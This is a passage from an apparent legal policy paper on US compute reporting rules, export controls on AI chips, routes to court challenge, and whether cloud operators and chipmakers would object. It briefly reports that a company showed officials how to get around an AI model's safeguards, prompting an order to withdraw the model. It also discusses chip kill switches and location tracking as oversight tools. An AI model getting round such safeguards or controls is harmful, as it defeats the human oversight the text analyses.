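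The narrow law looks like the $10,000 cash rule, and the broad law looks like New York's. Neither requires suspicion of anyone, which troubled Engelmayer but not the majority in *Shultz*. The threshold is probably the best way to reconcile the two decisions. A high threshold limits the demand without requiring individual suspicion, but only if the size of a purchase is related to the danger. That is plausible if the government is worried about training very powerful models. It is much less plausible if the worry is online fraud, which a customer could commit with a few chips, and a judge might then find even a high threshold arbitrary.

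The government would also have to explain why subpoenas to particular operators would not be enough. It might have a better answer than New York did, because people outside a data centre are unlikely to notice a training run, whereas neighbours notice when strangers come and go from an apartment. But an agency that had never tried targeted requests would still struggle to prove that they fail.

A safety purpose should also help the government. *Patel* allows searches without a warrant only if their main purpose differs from ordinary crime control, though *Shultz* upheld bank reports that Congress wanted largely for criminal investigations. Limits on sharing the data would strengthen the claim that the real purpose is safety and reduce the harm to the operator. Engelmayer was concerned that New York's law did not restrict sharing data with prosecutors or releasing it under public-records rules.

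The broad law would be vulnerable even with a higher threshold, because an operator could be fined without a chance to object first. The government could reply that *Patel* was about police officers arriving unannounced, whereas *Shultz* upheld regular reports, backed by penalties, without requiring prior review. The Supreme Court has not resolved this question, and an appeals court might not follow Engelmayer. Congress could avoid the risk by letting operators contest a demand before paying a fine, which would add little burden because few would probably do so.

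If courts treated cloud computing as a closely regulated industry, operators would lose most of their claim to a review before they comply. Courts probably would not do so today, because cloud computing is young and most of the rules that apply to it also apply to other businesses. Like a hotel, a data centre can serve dangerous customers without being dangerous itself. The new reporting law could hardly make the industry closely regulated on its own, and Sotomayor thought Los Angeles was wise not to argue that its ordinance did so for hotels. The government would have a somewhat easier case with a chipmaker under strict export controls, and Congress could bring both industries closer to closely regulated status by adding licences and regular inspections.

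Even then, the government would have to meet the three conditions from *Patel*. Either version would do well on certainty and regularity, because it sets in advance who must report, what they must report and when. Under the broad law, the government would have more trouble showing that reports on people who rent two chips are necessary.

The narrow law would therefore probably survive a challenge, and a court that followed Engelmayer would block the broad one. Congress could then raise the threshold, require less information in each report and add a review, so an operator that won would most likely end up with a narrower duty to report.

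## Compute reporting rules and the routes to court they leave open

In 2024 the US Commerce Department published two proposals that resembled the narrow law just described. Neither was final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind their AI provisions. The government has since relied mainly on export controls, the legal basis that gives a company the least chance of challenging a rule in court.

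### The unfinished proposals of 2024

In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud operators verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. Operators would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The part on identifying customers came from an older order, issued in 2021, that remained in force after the revocation, but the department does not appear to have completed that part of the rule.

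The second proposal came that September from the department's export control agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added AI to the agency's surveys of American industry, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Companies would have reported every quarter if they did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

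- train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- acquire a cluster of machines with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cloud operator could have met the second condition without training any model itself. A cluster exactly at that threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full theoretical speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A training run could therefore start and finish between two quarterly reports, which is presumably why the agency also wanted to know about plans.

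A Senate bill from the same year, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, used the same figures of 10²⁶ and 10²⁰, with a lower networking speed. It lapsed when that Congress ended. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on compute providers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, bind only developers. The European Union's AI Act likewise makes the developer notify the European Commission when a training run passes 10²⁵ operations.

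### The export rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now matters more to data centres. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a company to have a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule is meant to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

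The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and the total can include chips in several linked data centres. An operator that already supplied that much to such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

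The rule requires licences, but it also makes companies gather and report information. Data centres, chip factories abroad and exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction.

The same rule formally cancelled the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

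### Bills on chips and on AI developers

Export controls are hard to enforce if nobody knows where chips go after a sale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed this after a hearing in December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

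The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would rely less on such assurances. It would require exported AI chips to have a technical means of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else, reached an unauthorised user or been tampered with. Lau and colleagues describe a push to add stricter chip controls to the year-end defence bill, which is probably also the Chip Security Act's best chance of passing soon. Another 2025 bill, from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have officials draft proposals for monitoring AI hardware automatically and continuously.

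Three broader bills regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, their main duties fall on developers, not on cloud operators or chipmakers:

- *FRONTIER Act.* The original U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold for coverage after public comment. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.
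- *MONITOR Act.* Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- *SAFE AI Act.* This is still a discussion draft. The government could make developers state and respect limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, so a developer would probably have to account for what it used. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

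A developer that registers under a compute threshold also discloses that it has crossed the threshold. But these duties are addressed to the developer, so it would not need its cloud operator to object on its behalf.

### Three statutes and three kinds of review

A company can challenge most federal rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It sues in an ordinary federal court, which can cancel a rule if the agency exceeded its powers, violated the Constitution, skipped a required step or had no sensible reason. The company can sue without breaking the rule first. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug makers contest a labelling rule before anyone enforced it, because otherwise they had to change their labels or risk prosecution. The rule stays in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, and the judge has no deadline to decide.

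This kind of review is available for reporting rules under the Defense Production Act. Section 705 lets the President demand reports from anyone to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no government agency already has adequate data. A cloud operator could argue that a survey of commercial AI has too little to do with defence, though the military's use of AI makes that argument harder to win. It might do better by showing that the government already had the figures from developers.

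The risk a company takes by refusing to report under section 705 depends on how the government asks. If the government issues a subpoena and the company refuses, the government must go to a district court, which hears the company before ordering it to comply. If the government issues a regulation instead, wilfully failing to report is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A company that objects to a regulation would therefore be wise to report while it sues, or to ask the judge to suspend the requirement before it refuses to report.

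Companies can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act when an agency acts under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA applies only if the President has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, so a rule about purely domestic customers would be vulnerable. It also forbids the government to regulate the exchange of "informational materials", even indirectly. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked orders that would have barred American companies from hosting the video app TikTok. A cloud operator would have a weaker argument, because renting out chips to train a model is less like publishing than hosting videos is.

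The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis of the November rule, is much less favourable to court challenges. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's work under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. The department could therefore put its rule into force on the day of publication and invite comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. A company cannot ask a judge to cancel the rule solely because the threshold is arbitrary or the department ignored the evidence.

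A company can still bring two claims, that an export rule violates the Constitution or that the department plainly exceeded its powers. A Chinese textile maker brought the second claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), after the department restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour. It argued that the Act did not allow restrictions on human rights grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the restriction, because a company must show that officials broke a clear and mandatory limit, not merely that they misread the statute.

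A company accused of breaking an export rule gets a hearing inside the department before it has to pay a civil penalty, but this is a risky way to test a rule. The statute sets the maximum penalty per violation at $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each missing customer counted as a violation, leaving 20 customers out of one report could cost $6 million or more. Morrison Foerster thinks the department's claims about the legal status of some earlier data centre arrangements are contestable, but an operator might be able to contest them only at such a hearing.

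The right to petition under Section 702, which still applies to directives in force, looks generous beside these routes:

| | Section 702 of FISA | Defense Production Act | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to petition | Yes, in the FISA Court | No special right; ordinary lawsuit, or defence against a subpoena | No special right; ordinary lawsuit | No special right; only constitutional claims and clear excess of power |
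| Deadline for decision | 30 days, extendable | None | None | None |
| Duty during the case | Continues unless the judge changes it | Continues under a regulation unless a judge suspends it; a subpoena needs a court order | Continues unless a judge suspends it | Continues unless a judge suspends it |
| Can the company raise customers' rights? | Very likely | Not Fourth Amendment rights; perhaps others | Not Fourth Amendment rights; perhaps others | Not Fourth Amendment rights; perhaps others |
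| Secrecy | Company must keep the directive secret | Rule is public; officials can keep reports confidential | Rule is public; government can show a judge classified evidence privately | Rule is public; reports are generally confidential |
| Protection from lawsuits for complying | Yes | Yes, even if a court later cancels the rule | Yes, for acts in good faith | No general protection |

The entries on customers' rights include "perhaps others" because American courts sometimes let a seller assert its buyers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, a beer seller successfully challenged a law that discriminated against young men. Courts treat Fourth Amendment rights as more personal, which makes them harder for a company to assert on its customers' behalf. The three statutes also lack the wording about challenging an order's legality that helped Yahoo.

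### Compelled speech and trade secrets

A company could also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. This argument is weak when the company must report a count of chips. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to disclosing its holdings to a regulator, and the appeals court in Washington rejected the claim, partly because only the regulator would see the disclosure. Judge Engelmayer was not persuaded by a free speech argument in Airbnb's case either.

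A company's case against a reporting rule is stronger if the rule makes it give an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The judges thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. The cloud proposal of January 2024 would have required an operator to judge whether a customer's model might help with cyberattacks, which is a more technical and less political judgment. A government could avoid the problem by asking for the number of chips and making the assessment itself.

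The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property, after a pesticide maker objected to the government's use and disclosure of its test data. The company had a claim for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted knowing that officials could disclose them.

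A cloud operator's customer list or a chipmaker's sales figures could qualify as trade secrets. Giving them to a regulator that keeps them confidential would probably not destroy their value, but publishing them might, and so might passing them to an agency that buys compute from the same companies. A company that sues over the lost value can usually only win money afterwards, so these suits rarely stop a report. However, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law in 2002 because it let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, which would have ended their secrecy. Such suits are therefore most useful against reporting rules with weak confidentiality protections.

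### When the AI developer can sue for itself

Yahoo's customers did not know about the surveillance, but a developer that rents a large cluster can tell from a published rule that its cloud operator will report it. The developer would therefore probably have standing to sue.

Even without a Fourth Amendment right in the operator's billing records, the developer could argue that the agency lacked the power to make the rule or had no good reason for it. If the report would reveal the size or timing of a training run, the developer can also explain the commercial harm better than the operator, which may not know what the run is for.

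The TikTok litigation shows that people can get a court to block an order directed at someone else. The government's 2020 orders applied to companies that provided hosting and other services to the app. TikTok challenged them, and so did three users who earned money from their videos. On 30 October 2020, less than two weeks before the main restrictions were due to start, a judge in Philadelphia blocked the orders at the three users' request. The users had no contract with the hosting companies, but they would have lost their audience.

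Large developers have the money and lawyers to challenge compute reporting rules in court, so it matters less if a compute operator doesn't object to those rules than if a provider doesn't object to a surveillance order. A developer might still hesitate to sue, because the Commerce Department would be able to block its next model if Congress passed the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act.

Customers cannot challenge the government's secret demands in the operator's place. After a routine report, an agency could subpoena the operator about one customer's jobs, or send a Section 702 directive for messages stored on the operator's machines. The customer would know about the published rule but not the extra demand. The same problem arises when an exporter reports that a chip has been diverted, since the exporter has little reason to tell the buyer about the report.

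Foreign customers have fewer rights even when they know. In 2020, the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia therefore has no constitutional claim against the November rule, and section 4821 removes the ordinary administrative claims. The Malaysian operator, also a foreign company, has the same problem. The American company that exports the chips, often a chipmaker or a cloud operator building abroad, is then best placed to object.

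### What would make an objection workable

Congress could begin by allowing ordinary court review of reporting duties imposed under the export laws, but not of other export decisions. The exclusion in section 4821 exists because export decisions often involve intelligence and foreign policy, and because the department may need to close a loophole quickly. Those reasons are persuasive for refusing a licence to a suspected front company, but weaker for a standing duty to count chips, because a judge can examine that duty's threshold and cost in public.

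The company must also know whom to sue. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a draft federal bill on reporting by data centre operators that includes civil penalties but names no federal agency to collect them. States could choose to receive the reports and impose fines themselves. An operator with sites in ten states might then have to contest the same duty ten times. The advantage of state enforcement is that the law could still be used if a federal agency did nothing. Sending all legal challenges to a single federal court would preserve that advantage and avoid conflicting rulings.

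A right to challenge a demand on any legal ground would let an operator raise its customers' rights, as Yahoo did. This matters most for secret demands, because nobody else can object to them. It is less useful for a public rule, because a developer can present its own case and might disagree with its operator about what to argue. The right could therefore be limited to cases where the customer has not received notice. It would add little for foreign customers abroad, who have few constitutional rights for the operator to raise.

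Deciding whether the company must report while it waits is harder. A judge cannot undo the disclosure once officials have seen a customer list, so a company that must report first may gain nothing of value by winning. But if the government must wait, it could learn about a dangerous training run only after it had finished. A leaked draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic circulated among lawmakers in 2026 provoked a similar dispute. Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the bill would let courts halt an AI model for 45 days. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

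Disputes over reports allow a compromise that disputes over a model's release do not. The company could file the disputed report with the court under seal, without paying fines, and the agency could read it only if the agency won. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for hotels, in which police may guard a guest register until the hearing. A judge could let the agency read the report early if the government showed an urgent danger. The government would have to wait somewhat longer, but it would still get complete information from the date the report was due.

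A deadline would limit the delay. Apple's experience shows how long a case can take without one. The FISA Court's 30-day deadline would be a reasonable model for a dispute about one demand, though it may be too short if the company needs to see classified material, as in the case of late 2014. The 29-day training run in the earlier example could also finish before a court with that deadline ruled, but a duty to report plans in advance would leave time for a ruling before the run began. A challenge to an entire rule needs longer, because both sides may want evidence about its costs and benefits.

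Congress could also require the agency to tell a customer when it asks an operator for more information than the published rule requires. The customer could then object, which would be the most direct remedy for secrecy. But a company diverting chips to China would also learn of the investigation and could hide them. To reduce that risk, a judge could let the agency delay the notice for a fixed period and require a new explanation for each extension. Some customers would still learn too late to prevent the disclosure, but they could contest what the government did with the information.

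Protection from lawsuits is the feature companies are most likely to request, and it is fair to those that must report. But it also removes one of the reasons Yahoo had for going to court. Congress could limit the protection to information that a rule or order requires. An operator that volunteered a customer's files would then remain liable, so operators would have a financial reason to ask a judge whenever it was unclear how much the government could demand.

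## Whether cloud operators and chipmakers would have reason to object

The ability to challenge orders in court matters only if some company wants to use it. Cloud operators and chipmakers have the money and lawyers to do so, but they also sell to the government, need its permission to export, and sometimes compete with the AI developers they would report on.

### Why technology companies resist

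The best-known theory of corporate resistance to surveillance comes from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) he argued that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook restrain surveillance because agencies depend on them for data. The companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and he described three ways they do it:

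- They insist on formal procedure, give the minimum the law requires, and go to court.
- They design products that make surveillance harder, for example with encryption.
- They campaign against surveillance among the public and in legislatures.

Compute companies could use all of these methods. A cloud operator could refuse to identify a customer without a formal order, and a chipmaker could decline to build location tracking into its chips. But an operator could not easily avoid a duty to count chips by redesigning its service, because billing requires knowing how many chips each customer rents.

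Rozenshtein thought this resistance strengthened democratic control when it brought surveillance before Congress and the courts, but weakened it when a company's design stopped the government from using lawful powers. *Cooperation or Resistance?*, a 2018 Harvard Law Review chapter, quotes his warning against relying on companies to repair undemocratic surveillance policy. He wrote that companies' views can be idiosyncratic, and that the trust they gain by opposing the government may turn out to be undeserved.

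Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, is much harsher. In *Beware of Giant Tech Companies Bearing Jurisprudential Gifts* (2021), he argues that large technology companies care about privacy only as far as their business interests require. His main example is Microsoft's dispute over emails stored in Ireland. The government had a warrant based on probable cause, which is the main legal protection for privacy, so he thinks Microsoft was really asking for less regulation. He accepts that company lawsuits may be a useful stopgap while individuals have trouble suing, but thinks the public should decide how much privacy it gets.

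He seems right about the motive in most of the known cases. That matters less than he suggests, because a selfish company can still make a good argument. In 2007, Yahoo's worry about being sued did not weaken its argument that the government needed a warrant.

*Cooperation or Resistance?* tries to predict when a company will resist, and finds that it depends on recent public criticism, the technical design of the company's products, its business model, and what its corporate customers want. For 13 years, for example, Google scanned Gmail messages to target advertising, despite complaints from individual users. Once the practice bothered companies that might buy its paid products, Google announced that it would stop.

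The influence of corporate customers is probably the most relevant factor for compute providers. Customers above a high reporting threshold would mostly be large AI developers, each worth a great deal to its operator, so an operator would listen to them more carefully than an email company listens to one user.

### A simple decision rule

A company that considers only its own interests should object when:

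*p* × *B* + *R* > *L* + *F* + *D*

Here *p* is the company's chance of winning, *B* the burden it would avoid by winning, and *R* the reputation it would gain by objecting. *L* is the legal cost, *F* the expected penalties, and *D* the expected harm from displeasing officials.

The table applies this to three invented disputes. The first two are over the narrow and broad monthly reports on cloud customers described earlier, and the third is over a duty to verify where exported chips are. The table leaves reputation at zero for now.

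| | Cloud operator, narrow report | Cloud operator, broad report | Chipmaker, location duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden avoided by winning | $0.7 million | $538 million | $855 million |
| Chance of winning | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Expected gain | $0.1 million | $269 million | $43 million |
| Legal cost | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Penalties | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected cost of displeasure | $56 million | $56 million | $200 million |
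| Net result | −$59 million | +$210 million | −$160 million |

The published figures behind it are these:

- The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 reporting proposal would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total and cover at most 15 of them, or about 333 hours each.
- Amazon's cloud business had sales of $107.6 billion in 2024.
- In 2022 the Defence Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.
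- Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sold $17.1 billion of products to China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025.
- Nvidia said in May 2025 that a new licence requirement would cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

Everything else is an assumption. The narrow report costs $200 an hour for ten years and drives no customers away. The broad report costs the operator 1% of one year's sales, and the location duty costs the chipmaker 10% of one year's sales to China. Half of any lost sales would have been profit. Officials have a 5% chance of retaliating, by taking away a quarter of the $9 billion contract or blocking $8 billion of chip sales. All three companies keep complying while they sue, so they pay no penalties. The chances of winning are guesses, based on the weak case against a narrow report and the very limited court review of export rules.

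On these numbers, the cloud operator would sue over the broad report but not the narrow one. Even if officials wouldn't hold a lawsuit against the company, the narrow report would cost less than the legal fees. The chipmaker would need about a 24% chance of winning to make a lawsuit worthwhile, which is hard to reach under the export laws.

Reputation could change the first result if it brought the operator a gain worth $59 million, or about 0.1% more sales in one year. Resisting surveillance was worth at least that much to some companies after the Snowden leaks. *Cooperation or Resistance?* notes that analysts predicted at the time that American technology companies would lose between $35 billion and $180 billion. But an operator that fought a report on very large training runs might seem to be avoiding safety rules, and could damage its reputation instead.

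The formula also leaves out cheaper ways of objecting than suing. A company can file comments on a proposed rule, lobby officials, or ask a member of Congress for an amendment. It will sue only if it expects to do better in court than by these methods.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has objected forcefully to building controls into its chips, though not in court. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which stated that Nvidia's chips do not and should not contain hidden means of access or remote shutdown, and noted that hospital scanners and air traffic systems use the chips.

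The statement appeared in English and Chinese. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia's executives over suspected tracking features in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia also urged American policymakers to drop their proposals for tracking or disabling chips. It had two commercial reasons to speak. It could lose Chinese customers if they suspected its chips had hidden controls, and a new law could confirm that suspicion.

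The security argument is strong against a kill switch, since a hacker who found one could disable equipment worldwide. It is weaker against location checks, because a server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message, which doesn't require the ability to switch the chip off.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that would let data centre operators monitor their own chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory, whereas a smuggler presumably would not install Nvidia's software. But Nvidia's plan shows that it objects to compulsory tracking more than to the technology.

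Lobbying has worked well for Nvidia, which got what it wanted on two measures without having to persuade a judge. In January 2025 it attacked the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which the Commerce Department abandoned four months later. Later that year it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and some other countries. Congress left the act out of the annual defence bill. Others also opposed both measures, so Nvidia was not solely responsible for these outcomes.

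The government's control over licences is the main reason to doubt that Nvidia would sue. The Trump administration had called H20 sales to China a "loophole", but allowed them in July 2025 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied hard for them, according to CPO Magazine. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December the President announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China if the government received 25%.

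Nvidia had an unusually good legal argument against the 15% payment. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. But winning would not have forced officials to grant the licences, and 85% of the revenue was better than none. If Nvidia did not sue over billions of dollars when it had such a good argument, it is unlikely to sue over a duty to report where its chips are.

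### Cloud operators as suppliers, investors and rivals

Large cloud operators have not opposed every duty to report on their customers. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that companies running powerful AI in their data centres should have to know who their customers were. Such a duty probably suits a company that already checks its customers and can spread the cost over billions of dollars of sales, and a small competitor would find it harder to comply.

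Operators object more when a rule limits their sales, as the formula predicts. Oracle, which was building data centres abroad, publicly attacked the worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 because it would have restricted where American companies could install advanced chips.

Their ties to AI developers make it harder to predict whether they would object. Amazon and Google both supply computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, so they lose if a report damages Anthropic or drives it away. But they may also gain, because they develop rival AI models. They train these models in their own data centres, so a report that covered an operator's own use would give it a reason to protect its secrets as well as its customers'.

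The motives of an operator that depends on a few large customers are less mixed. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. It would probably contest a demand if a customer that important asked it to, particularly if the customer paid the legal fees.

An episode in June 2026 suggests that a supplier may also help the government against its own customer. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models after a company showed officials how to get around the safeguards on one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the company only as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. It was reportedly Amazon (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

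If that report is right, Amazon acted against its short-term interest as an investor, and it may well have been worried about safety. Amazon did not reveal how much computing power Anthropic was using, which a compute report would do. But if a supplier is willing to take a concern like this to officials, a developer could not safely assume that it would go to court to keep its records from them.

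### Whether dependent companies sue

The formula suggests that a company with a lot to lose from angering the government will rarely sue. Some older evidence supports this. The telephone company Qwest claimed it lost government contracts because it refused to give the NSA customer records without a warrant after the attacks of 2001. Whether or not that was the reason, other companies could have concluded that refusing was risky.

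Microsoft's history suggests otherwise. In 2016 it sued over the government's routine use of secrecy orders, which stopped it from telling customers about demands for their data, often indefinitely. Microsoft dropped the case after the Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017, as *Cooperation or Resistance?* describes. At the time, it was also still fighting the warrant for emails in Ireland. Neither dispute prevented it from sharing in the defence cloud contract of 2022.

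Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026 are a harder test, because officials did retaliate. The company had a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. It refused to drop its bans on the defence department using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

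On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Defence Secretary, gave Anthropic three days to allow "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, the basis of the 2024 reporting proposal, to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military.

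Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two statutes against it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully punished it for criticising them, and had denied it a chance to respond before they acted.

The other case has gone badly for Anthropic. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the exclusion, and on 25 September a divided panel upheld it, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

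Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

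So a company that depends on the government's favour will sometimes sue it. But by the time Anthropic sued, the President had already told agencies to stop using its products, so it had less to lose. Anthropic was also defending itself against a punishment, whereas a cloud operator would be inviting punishment by contesting a report.

The dispute also suggests that the table's estimate of the cost of official displeasure may be too low. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its $200 million agreement, because the government had pressured its other customers. If a cloud operator's possible loss were ten times the amount in the table, the lawsuit over the broad report would turn from a gain of $210 million into a loss of about $300 million. But the government would find it much harder to do without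 Amazon or Microsoft, which run many of its systems, so the chance of retaliation may be well below 5%.

Anthropic behaved differently in June, when the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend all foreigners' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had first tried to persuade the company to pause the release. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that ten days before the order, the President had set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, which expressly required no licence.

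Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. It disputed how serious the weakness was, saying other companies' public models could find the same flaws. Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was plausible, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an "export", since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. Anthropic therefore had legal as well as factual grounds to object.

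Anthropic negotiated instead. About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were back by 1 July, 19 days after the order. Even a court with the FISA Court's 30-day deadline might not have ruled by then.

It remains unclear whether official displeasure led to the order. Just Security questioned why the department had singled out Anthropic, and Hegseth publicly celebrated. But Sacks described a serious danger that the company had refused to fix. Whichever account is true, a company deciding whether to object to something else would have reason to hesitate, because officials could shut down a product the same evening under a law that leaves little room for judicial review.

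The two disputes suggest a company is more likely to sue when officials have already taken away what it wanted to keep, and to negotiate when officials can quickly give it back. Two decisions by one company are not much evidence, but Nvidia's acceptance of the revenue-sharing terms fits the pattern. Most cloud operators and chipmakers still have their contracts and licences, so they would probably negotiate.

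A trade association can make objecting safer for a company, because officials cannot easily punish one member for the group's objection. Four technology associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. An association could challenge a public reporting rule in the same way, but it could do much less about a secret demand, because the company that received the demand might not be allowed to tell the association.

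### Objections that also protect customers

Google's refusal of a government subpoena in 2006 shows how a company can defend its users and its business at the same time. The Justice Department wanted millions of search queries to help defend a law on children's internet use. Google argued that handing them over could reveal who its users were, would be burdensome and would endanger trade secrets. It eventually handed over only some of the records, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied without objection. Google was also about to launch a censored search engine in China, and many commentators thought it wanted to improve its reputation for protecting privacy.

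Users can benefit when a company objects to a government demand, whatever its motive. The company's interests are most likely to match its customers' when they know about the demand and can switch to a competitor. Both conditions hold reasonably well in the case of Nvidia's opposition to kill switches. A hospital or a foreign data centre would not want a chip that someone else could turn off, and some Chinese buyers could choose a Huawei chip instead.

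The interests diverge when a company asks only for permission to sell, as Nvidia did with the H20. They may also diverge in a trade secrets case. An operator could persuade a judge to keep its prices and total capacity out of a report but leave in its customers' names. That would protect the operator from competitors but would not help a developer hide a training run.

Companies have the least commercial reason to object to secret demands, which are the ones that nobody else can contest. A customer who doesn't know about a demand can't threaten to leave because of it, and a company that resists gets no credit until the case becomes public, which took more than five years in Yahoo's case. An operator might still object on principle, or because it expected the demand to leak.

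### Using litigation to defeat safety reporting

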